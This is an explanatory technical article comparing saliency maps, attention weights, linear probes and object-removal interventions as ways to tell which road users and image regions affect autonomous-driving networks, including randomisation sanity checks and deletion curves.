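# Do saliency maps and probes agree with object interventions in driving networks?

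## What saliency maps, probes and interventions each measure

A driving network is a neural network trained to turn sensor data, or a list of detected road users, into steering, a speed or a planned path. Its behaviour comes from learned weights rather than hand-written rules, so reading the code does not explain why a car slowed. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that a network with few intermediate outputs leaves engineers little to inspect when it goes wrong.

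Engineers have therefore turned to indirect methods. Some compute a saliency map, which scores each pixel, region or object by how much it mattered to the output. Some train a linear probe, a linear model that estimates a chosen quantity, such as the distance to another car, from the network's internal activations (the numbers that its layers pass on). Others intervene by removing or moving an object in the scene, holding everything else fixed, and observing how the plan changes. These methods measure different quantities, so their results are not competing estimates of a single quantity called importance, and some of the disagreements between them follow from the definitions alone.

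### Three kinds of driving network

A camera-to-steering network predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Tampuu and colleagues trace the idea to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a shallow network that predicted the steering angle from camera and radar images and kept a test car in its lane on public roads. NVIDIA later trained a large convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image, to steer a commercial car on highways and residential streets. The input to such a network doesn't list objects separately, so a pedestrian appears only as a patch of pixels.

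An object-list network receives a list of road users that a perception system has already found. The driving policies in Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, receive the state of the ego vehicle (the car the network drives), up to 127 surrounding vehicles and a map. A researcher can remove a car from this input by deleting its entry.

Vision-language-action models combine a vision encoder, a language model and a component that produces the motion, and many also write out their reasoning. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) studies Alpamayo 1, which has a 27-block vision encoder, a 36-layer language model and a 36-layer "trajectory expert" that generates the path. The model samples paths from a learned distribution, so two runs on the same image can differ, which complicates comparing paths before and after an intervention.

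### A toy planner

A planner with one rule is enough to separate the methods. Let d be the distance in metres to the car ahead, and let the planner choose the speed

v = min(15, max(0, 0.5(d − 5))) metres per second.

Suppose a planner sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the car ahead. Within 5 metres, the vehicle stands still. Beyond that, its speed rises by half a metre per second for each extra metre of gap, up to a maximum of 15 metres per second at 35 metres. It also drives at this maximum on an empty road. Suppose also that the planner has a hidden unit, one number among its activations, which stores the distance to a car in the next lane, and that no later step of the calculation uses this number.

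### Gradient saliency and its relatives

The oldest of these maps comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It uses the derivative of an image classifier's score S for some class, w = ∂S/∂I, computed at the given image I, and gives each pixel the largest absolute value of w across its colour channels. Close to that image, the score is approximately a linear function of the pixel values with coefficients w, so a small change to a pixel with a high value moves the score a lot. For a driving network, the steering angle or speed replaces the class score.

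Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the approximation holds in a small neighbourhood of the input, but removing a car from the road is a large change. At d = 25, the toy planner drives at 10 m/s with a slope of 0.5, and removing the car adds 5 m/s, so the gradient and the removal both mark the car as relevant. At d = 3, the planner has stopped the vehicle, and moving the car a few centimetres either way makes no difference. The slope is therefore 0, yet removing the car adds 15 m/s. A gradient map would not show the car that holds the vehicle at a standstill, even though both calculations are correct.

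Other networks can have flat stretches like the toy's. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-line network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a standard building block of neural networks. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

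(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The baseline is supposed to represent absence, and for images they suggest a black one. The toy planner has a single input, so by completeness the score of the car ahead is the speed at d minus the speed at the baseline distance.

| d (m) | Speed (m/s) | Slope | Effect of removal (m/s) | Integrated gradients, baseline 0 m | Integrated gradients, baseline 35 m |
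|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.5 | +5 | 10 | −5 |
| 40 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

With a baseline of 35 metres, which places the car too far away to matter, integrated gradients reproduce the removal effect with the opposite sign. With a baseline of 0, the counterpart of an all-black image, they rank the three scenes in the opposite order, because a distance of zero means a car touching the bumper rather than an empty road. An engineer can therefore make the two methods match by choosing the right baseline, but it is much less clear what that baseline would be for a camera image.

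When a function has several inputs, there is even more freedom in how to assign importance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, which could describe a planner that obeys the lower of two speed limits. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁. A method from economics that averages over the order in which the inputs appear assigns half to each. Setting either input to zero, the simplest form of removal, reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one attribution to the other seems somewhat subjective. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that one prediction has to determine an importance score for every feature, and infinitely many sets of scores fit it.

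Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps Aᵏ, each a coarse grid of the places where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output y over the Z cells of each grid and uses the averages as weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

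The ReLU keeps only the regions that push the output up. This suits a classifier, because someone explaining the label "dog" doesn't need the evidence for "cat". It can mislead when the output is speed. A feature map that responds to the car ahead lowers the speed, so its weight is negative and the ReLU removes it. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that negates the gradient to mark the regions that count against the output. An engineer who wants to see reasons for braking needs that version, or an output defined as deceleration.

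### Attention weights

Many object-list networks and all the vision-language-action models contain attention layers, which let one element of the input draw information from the others. In the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made standard, each element has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer takes the dot product of one element's query, such as the ego vehicle's, with every element's key, divides by the square root of the key dimension, and applies a softmax to get positive attention weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights. The weights describe how information is routed at one layer.

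*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that because the shares must sum to one, the layer cannot turn them all down together when no element deserves attention. If such a layer is placed in front of the toy planner and can draw only on the car ahead, that car's weight is 1 at 3, 25 and 40 metres, while the removal effect falls from 15 to 5 to 0. If the car in the next lane is added, it also takes a share, even though its distance reaches the hidden unit but goes no further. The weight also leaves out the size of the value, and a large share of a vector close to zero contributes very little. For this reason, *Importance is in your attention* (Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues, 2022) scores road users by the size of the whole contribution.

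The best-known evidence that attention weights can differ from influence comes from text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text models with one attention layer and compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and 0 for no correspondence. On movie reviews, the attention weights of a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions had a tau of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. For one negative review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. In a simpler network without recurrence, attention agreed much more closely with gradients, with a tau of about 0.65. A likely reason is that the recurrent network blends each word with its neighbours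 before the attention layer, so each weight applies to a mixture of words. Deep driving networks also blend their elements, but measurements on those networks are needed to establish how far the text result applies to them.

### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) train a probe, which is a linear classifier softmax(Wh + b), to predict a label from the activations h of one layer. Training updates only W and b, and the network stays frozen. For a continuous quantity such as distance, the probe can be a linear regression. A probe measures whether a layer contains information about a factor in a form that a linear model can read.

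A probe on the toy planner's hidden unit recovers the distance to the next-lane car perfectly, but deleting that car doesn't change the speed. The gradient of the speed with respect to that distance is also zero, so in this case the gradient and the removal agree with each other but not with the probe.

Probe accuracy is an imperfect measure even of whether information is present in a network. On an untrained handwritten-digit network, Alain and Bengio found that the random early layers cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A good score may therefore reflect how easy the quantity is to compute from the input, so Jeon and colleagues report how much a probe improves on one trained on the raw input. A poor score does not prove that the information is absent, because a network may store a quantity in a code that only a more flexible decoder can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation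 Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes the presence of information from its linear decodability.

Something like the idle hidden unit also occurs in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers (attention-based image networks) that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' own positions influence the predicted count, although a probe can read the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately from the same positions, but the activations there no longer influence the prediction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that solve Sudoku and mazes, and reports that deleting the directions found by probes had effects comparable to deleting random directions. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) study a probe that detects truthfulness in a language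 model, and conclude in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features best aligned with the probe need not be those that drive the model's behaviour. None of these networks drives a car, but they show that the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output is not limited to contrived examples.

A network *encodes* a quantity if a decoder can recover it from the activations. It *attends* to an element if an attention layer gives that element weight. It *uses* an element if changing that element, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. The toy planner encodes the next-lane car but does not use it. It would attend to the car if the distance arrived through an attention layer.

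### Removing an object

An intervention changes one part of the input, scene or activations on purpose. The most common one in this field takes an object away, and the removal effect is the resulting change in the plan. For the toy planner that is a difference between two speeds. For a network that plans a path, Panda and colleagues average the sampled paths into one mean path for the original image and another for the edited image. Their average deviation is the mean distance between the two over all T time steps,

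AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖,

and their final deviation is the distance at the last step. Averaging reduces the effect of random sampling but does not abolish it. Every removal effect sits on a noise floor, the change in the plan that occurs without any meaningful change to the scene, and an effect below that floor is no evidence of use.

Removing an object is one of several possible interventions. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) leaves the object in place, changes its motion, and scores its importance by how the ego vehicle's driving changes. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) removes all visual input. In one simulated scene with a stationary car in the way, the model braked with full vision and drove on with none.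 This shows that the model used the images, but not which part of them it used. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) masks a single object, the one named in the model's written reasoning, in every camera view where it appears.

A researcher can remove an object from an object list by deleting its entry, but removing it from a camera image means filling the gap with new pixels. A black rectangle on the road may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be responding to the odd rectangle rather than to the object's absence. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that when a prediction changes after a removal, it is hard to separate the effect of losing the feature from the noise the removal introduced. Removal from an object list also needs a baseline, as integrated gradients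 do, though the baseline is less visible. If a programmer codes "no car" as d = 0 in the toy planner, removing a car at 25 metres lowers the speed from 10 to 0 instead of raising it to 15. A removal effect of zero can also mislead when a second cue would have produced the same action on its own.

### What counts as agreement

A slope, a share of attention and a shift in metres are in different units, so "agree" has to mean something weaker than equality. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the raw values of different explanation methods are not directly comparable. They instead compared the set of top features, their order and their signs.

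Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the common features that also hold the same position, sign agreement counts only those that push the output in the same direction, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is pairwise rank agreement, the fraction of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Studies of driving networks also use Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation between the scores themselves is to a straight line. If the aim is to flag objects, the natural measures are recall, the share of truly influential objects that a method flags, and precision, the share of flagged objects that are truly influential.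 An object usually counts as truly influential if removing it has an effect above some threshold, so both measures treat the intervention as ground truth.

An invented scene with five road users shows how far these measures can diverge.

| Road user | Saliency score | Removal effect (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| Cyclist | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrian | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Parked van | 0.06 | 0.2 |
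| Oncoming bus | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the car ahead dominates both columns. Spearman's correlation is exactly 0 because the two methods rank the other four objects in reverse order, and Kendall's tau is −0.2. The methods share their top object but only one of their top three. Suppose the saliency map flags every object above 0.05, which includes the car ahead, the van and the bus, and an object counts as influential if removing it changes the speed by more than 0.5 m/s. Recall is then 1 and precision is one third. With a speed threshold of 0.25 m/s, recall falls to one third. Researchers could correctly report either near-perfect agreement or none from this table, depending on the measure they chose.

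Published figures can also be interpreted in more than one way. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which record how the classifier's score changes when a patch of the image is masked, and found a rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images. They took this as a sign of faithfulness because older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but it is still a weak correlation, since the maximum is 1.

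The unit of comparison matters too. For an image classifier, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, two perturbation methods that score whole image regions, but only 0.001 between two gradient methods that score single pixels. They suggest that granularity may explain the difference, but the type of method changed as well, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In driving, a gradient map scores pixels and a removal scores objects, so researchers have to pool the pixel scores within each object before comparing them. The pooling method can change which object ranks higher. If a bus covers 10,000 pixels at a saliency of 0.01 each and a pedestrian covers 400 at 0.1, the bus ranks higher when the scores are summed (100 to 40), but the pedestrian ranks higher when they are averaged (0.1 to 0.01).

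## Randomisation checks: does the map depend on what the network learned?

Comparing a saliency map with a removal effect makes sense only if the map depends on the network's weights. If a network with quite different weights produces the same map, the map cannot show what one particular network uses. To test for this dependence in a randomisation check, an engineer replaces the learned weights with random ones, recomputes the map for the same image, and measures how much it has changed. The check is appealing largely because it takes little compute and requires no knowledge of which objects matter. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2018, and the little existing work on driving follows their procedure.

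### The 2018 tests

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they re-initialised layers one after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each step until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photos. In the independent version, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

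Another test uses a network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Training continues until the network gets more than 95% of the shuffled set right. By then it has memorised those images, but it can only guess the labels of new ones. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps carry no information about how images relate to their labels.

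The measures of similarity between two maps were Spearman's rank correlation over the pixels, calculated with and without the signs of the scores; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images by their means, variances and covariance; and a measure based on edge directions. Comparing gradient maps with noise gave values within 0.002 of zero on every measure, so even a modest similarity after randomisation is more than noise would produce.

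Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same on every architecture and dataset, even after all the weights had become random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero each time the calculation passes backwards through a ReLU, and it produces cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, the network estimates a child's age in months from a skeletal X-ray, so it outputs a number, as a steering network does. The guided backpropagation maps of the trained network and of a fully random one were virtually indistinguishable.

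For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. Without signs, the rank correlation with the original map stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after many blocks of the network had been randomised. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. In a driving network, the sign distinguishes an object that slows the car from one that speeds it up. A heat map that shows only magnitudes therefore omits the information that randomisation destroyed.

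### Edges, and why roads are a hard case

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detectors, which highlight sharp transitions in an image without using any model. They explain the resemblance using a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active, i.e. have outputs that the ReLU lets through. All positions across an even surface are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. The gradient changes at an edge because the state changes.

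A network can produce a saliency map that picks out a lane marking without having learned anything, as an example with one row of pixels shows. The brightness is 2 on asphalt and 9 on a lane marking two pixels wide, so the row is 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2. An untrained filter multiplies three neighbouring pixels by −3, 1 and 1 and adds the results. On plain asphalt the sum is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. Only the filter positions centred on the third and fourth pixels give positive sums (5 and 12). The gradients of the summed output with respect to the eight pixels are therefore 0, −3, −2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, which are nonzero only on the marking and the two pixels to its left.

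In a deep random network, the plain gradient is closer to noise and the outline disappears, but guided backpropagation keeps it. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues, who argue that the method partly reconstructs the input image. Products of gradient and input also keep the outline, because the input is one of the factors.

Lane markings, kerbs and vehicle outlines are among the strongest edges in a road image, and a competent driver should also use them. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) describes high activations on lane markings as expected in its maps for a lane-following network. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) infers from similar maps that a steering network learned to detect road markings, road borders and traffic cones. Both conclusions may well be right, since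 a network that stays in its lane presumably uses the lines, but an edge detector would have produced much the same maps, so they add little to what one would have guessed without them. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (2017) supports its map better by also shifting the highlighted pixels and recording the change in steering.

### Object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to object detectors. Many driving systems contain a detector, although the detector does not choose the path. The researchers tested three detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photos: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They computed maps for each with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, both with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several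 noisy copies of the image. They compared the maps of 15 sampled detections by SSIM and by eye. The comparison by eye used six criteria, such as whether the random network's map still looked like the output of an edge detector, and the highest possible score was 7.

All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, where the maps behaved like edge detectors. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1, with or without SmoothGrad. No method failed the label test, which used an SSD detector trained on randomly labelled sonar images of marine debris.

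The safest lesson from Padmanabhan and colleagues' tests is that a pass for one architecture does not carry over to another. They conclude more broadly that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, and that newer detectors seem easier to interpret, but they used 15 detections and a partly subjective score, and their own observations suggest a narrower reading. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to set to zero and reduces to the plain gradient, which had already passed in 2018. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept SSIM high even though the pattern's centre moved across the image. They also contradict themselves, since every method passes the weight test in their discussion but only EfficientDet-D0 does in their conclusion.

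### A steering network

Randomisation checks on driving networks are very rare. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, ran one on a camera-to-steering network. They used an optimiser to search for a small change to the image that shifts the predicted steering value by about 0.1, and their map records how much each pixel had to change. They then randomised the network from the output layer inwards. The rank correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to a minimum of 0.44 partway through and ended at 0.56 with every layer random.

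Safaei and colleagues conclude that the map depends substantially on the trained weights, and they attribute the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input. That seems fair, but 0.56 is high agreement with a network that has learned nothing. The starting value of 1.00 is also too high a baseline, because when they repeated the search on the intact network from slightly different starting points, the maps correlated at only 0.82 on average, over six frames. The drop due to randomisation is smaller when measured from 0.82. An engineer who sees a highlighted kerb in such a map cannot tell how much of the highlight a random network would also have produced.

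They also tested YOLOP, a perception network that marks the drivable area and lane lines. Randomisation plainly changed its maps, but it made them nearly constant, which leaves the rank correlation undefined.

A control experiment in the same work is more convincing than the randomisation. Safaei and colleagues retrained one copy of the steering network to steer by a small patch in the top left of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and keep using the road. They chose the patch's brightness so that both copies matched the original network's output equally well on 60 frames. The patch held 3.5 times as much of the map as chance would predict for the copy that used the patch, and 0.7 times as much for the copy that used the road. An edge detector could not have separated the two copies, because both received the same images. However, the patch was well away from the road, and a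 cue that overlaps a lane marking would be harder to isolate.

The choice of map still matters. Safaei and colleagues used their maps to score how differently the network treats a real image and its simulated counterpart, then repeated the scoring with plain gradients. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.13 for the steering network, compared with 0.87 for YOLOP's drivable area.

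We found no comparable check on a network that plans a path. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed maps for BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, three planners that take six camera images and output a path. It evaluated the maps with deletion and insertion curves and repeated the analysis with a rival saliency method. We also don't know whether anyone has randomised a driving network to test its attention weights. They would probably pass such a test easily, because they are computed directly from learned queries and keys. If small random values replaced those queries and keys, the softmax would spread attention almost evenly over the road users, and the map would change a great deal. That change would not show whether the trained attention weights track removal effects.

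### The dispute over the tests

The critics accept that a useful map should depend on the weights. They doubt that the 2018 procedure measures this well.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise alone can earn a good result. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor small, so the maps count as very different. A "saliency method" that drew random pixels would pass with top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, and this may explain part of their success in 2018.

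Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomisation at the output. The lower layers stay trained until the randomisation reaches them, and if they do not respond to an even stretch of grass, no layer above can make the grass relevant. Strong activations also tend to contribute more than weak ones even through random weights. If two groups of neurons are the same size, one is at least ten times as active as the other, and the more active group makes a positive contribution, their formula gives the weaker group about a 3% chance of contributing more. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. This objection is much weaker at the end of the cascade, where no trained layer remains, and guided backpropagation maps had still not changed there in the 2018 experiments.

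In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) randomised two ImageNet classifiers in the opposite order, from the input upwards. Every method scored better, including guided backpropagation, but their ranking changed only slightly. Both orders end with the same fully random network, so the scores differ because of how quickly the maps change along the way.

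They also propose two repairs. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which makes gradient-based methods do worse on the test but barely changes the result for guided backpropagation. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of entropy. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy of the histogram, and takes the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation. This measure ranks guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. Neither repair makes the test fully reliable. The original test and both repairs scored between about 0.52 and 0.74 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1, and in some settings purely random maps still ranked above Grad-CAM.

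Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different problem, which concerns the images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network may highlight it because nothing else is there, and a trained network should highlight it because it determines the label. The two maps then agree without any fault in the saliency method. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it influences both the trained model and the images. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, each image pairs two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso alone for the trained network, and both objects for a random one. The evidence consists of example maps, so it shows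 that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not how reliably.

This criticism applies fairly strongly to lane following. The lane marking is both the strongest edge in the image and the feature the network should use, so a map that stays the same after the weights are randomised may be insensitive to the weights or may simply be correct. A busy junction would be a better test, because a trained planner should respond to only one or two of many road users with equally sharp outlines.

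Researchers can also design a method to suit the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies both the product of gradient and input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Much of the input's outline then disappears from the maps under randomisation. This may be a real improvement, but Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method against the test can also select for noise.

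### What a failure or a pass establishes

Binder and colleagues recommend the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map, and advise against using its scores to rank methods. A yes-or-no test still needs a threshold for how much the map must change. Hedström and colleagues counted any change as a pass, and all the methods they tested passed. A stricter threshold would require the map to change clearly more than it does between repeated runs on the intact network.

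A map that fails such a test is of little use for finding out what a particular network does. Suppose one network brakes for pedestrians and another with the same architecture ignores them. A map that does not depend on the weights marks the pedestrian equally in both, but removing the pedestrian changes only the braking network's plan.

A map that fails randomisation checks can still agree with interventions on average. Guided backpropagation does poorly on these checks, but when Binder and colleagues covered regions of ImageNet photos with blurred patches, they found that it identified the regions that mattered to the classifier better than plain gradients did. This is probably because, in a photo of a single object, the object's outline is a good guess at what matters to almost any competent classifier. The guess goes wrong when a network has an unusual fault, which is what an engineer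 most needs to detect.

Passing a randomisation check establishes much less than failing one, because random weights change nearly everything a network computes, including quantities that never affect its output. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that an image classifier's maps changed greatly under randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That does not follow from the result. For example, a map that scored cars by the activity of all hidden units, including idle ones like those in the toy planner, would change under randomisation and so pass. It would still mark the car in the next lane, which the planner does not use.

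## Masking image regions: causal filtering and deletion curves

To find out whether an image region highlighted by a saliency map affects a network's driving output, an engineer has to alter the region and see whether the output changes. The easiest ways are to shift the pixels or paint over them, and researchers had tried both on steering networks by 2017.

### Shifting the salient pixels

PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, has five convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers that turn the detected features into a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) builds a saliency map for PilotNet using only its activations. The method averages the feature maps within each convolutional layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats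 this down to the input image. A region scores highly if it produces strong activations at every level. The calculation leaves out the fully connected layers, so the map alone cannot show that a region affects the steering.

Bojarski and colleagues ran a shift test to supply that evidence. They selected every pixel whose map value exceeded a threshold and added a border of 30 pixels. They then shifted only this salient region, only the background, and finally the whole image. Shifting the salient region changed the steering angle in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. They plot the results as three curves but don't quantify the differences.

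In this test, moving the whole image is better founded than most masking experiments because the resulting input is close to the training data. It roughly imitates the view from a car that has drifted off-centre, and NVIDIA had trained PilotNet on simulated off-centre views, each paired with the steering that brings the car back. Moving only part of the image produces a stranger input, because the picture no longer lines up along the edge of the moved region.

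The main weakness is that Bojarski and colleagues did not run a control in which they shifted a region of similar size chosen by another method, such as an edge detector. That region would also have contained lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars, and moving them would presumably have changed the steering too. Because the shifted region included a 30-pixel border, whose width they chose by trial, the test supports the general areas the map highlights rather than its fine detail. The test is good evidence that PilotNet steers by something in those areas, but it does little to show that this particular map is needed to find them.

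### Blacking out what the network attends to

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested regions one at a time. Its steering network has an attention layer that weights the cells of a 10 × 20 image grid and a recurrent layer that carries information from frame to frame. Kim and Canny expected the attention map to include too much, since the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as a bush where a road sign often stands.

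To filter the map, they scattered 500 random points over it, with more where attention was higher, and grouped them into clusters, or "blobs". They drew the tightest convex outline around each blob, set the pixels inside it to zero, and ran the network again. A blob stayed in the map only if blacking it out made the prediction worse. By this test, 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai dataset (about seven hours of Californian driving) and 58% on the HCE dataset (about one hour on highways) were spurious.

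"Spurious" here means that the network attends to a region without depending on it. This is almost the opposite of spurious reliance, where the network depends on something that should not affect its driving. If the filter is right, the attention maps had a precision of 38% and 42%, counted in blobs. Their recall is unknown because Kim and Canny masked only regions with high attention. PilotNet's background shift, by contrast, tests the regions that the map left out.

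As Kim and Canny describe it, the filter also measures a loss of accuracy against the human driver's steering rather than a removal effect, although they often write of a blob's effect on the network's output. Suppose the driver steered at 3 degrees, and the network outputs 5 degrees with a billboard visible and 1 degree with it blacked out. The output has moved by 4 degrees, but the error is 2 degrees both times, so the filter discards the billboard. This could happen fairly often, since their attention networks missed the driver's steering angle by about 2.5 degrees on average on the Comma.ai test data. An engineer who wants to know what the network uses should compare its two outputs with each other, not with the driver's steering.

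Redundancy also inflates the share of blobs counted as unused. If the left and right lane markings each suffice for steering, blacking out either one alone does not impair it, and the filter may discard both. But a black polygon is unusual on a road, and it could disturb the steering even where the network did not use the pixels beneath. The true share of unused blobs could therefore be lower or higher than 62%.

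It is also unclear what the intervention was, because the introduction describes setting a blob's attention weights to zero, while the method section describes setting its pixels to zero. Zeroing the weights only withholds those cells from the later layers, whereas zeroing the pixels also changes the features of neighbouring cells and makes the network recompute its attention weights.

### Deletion and insertion curves

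Kim and Canny's filter gives a yes or no for each blob. The usual way to score a whole map comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who worked on image classifiers. Their deletion procedure runs as follows:

1. Record the classifier's probability for its chosen class on the original image.
2. Set the N most salient remaining pixels to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
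4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels deleted, and compute the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the most important pixels first, the probability falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

A driving network has no class probability to plot, so researchers use the similarity between its output on the masked image and its output on the original. Suppose this similarity is 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 with 0, 20, 40 and 60% of the image masked. Joining the points with straight lines gives three strips, each 20 percentage points wide:

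20 × (1.0 + 0.6)/2 + 20 × (0.6 + 0.4)/2 + 20 × (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 16 + 10 + 7 = 33.

Masking that never changed the output would give an area of 60, so 33 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.55.

The area doesn't capture the shape of the curve. Similarities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 also give 33, although the top fifth of that map hardly matters to the network. Equal areas also don't mean that two maps agree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) shows this for neural networks that plan delivery routes. Deleting the highest-ranked stop changed the next decision in about half of all steps, and this share differed by no more than 0.02 between plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third attribution method. Yet the methods disagreed about which kind of input mattered.

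Deletion and insertion also reward different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a sharp map that hits a few decisive regions scores better on deletion, whereas a more spread-out map scores better on insertion, because the classifier needs supporting context to recognise anything in a nearly empty image. The paper favours deletion, which at least starts close to a real image. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number, but still consider visual inspection the better test. That is hard to accept after the edge-detector results, where guided backpropagation produced convincing maps for random networks.

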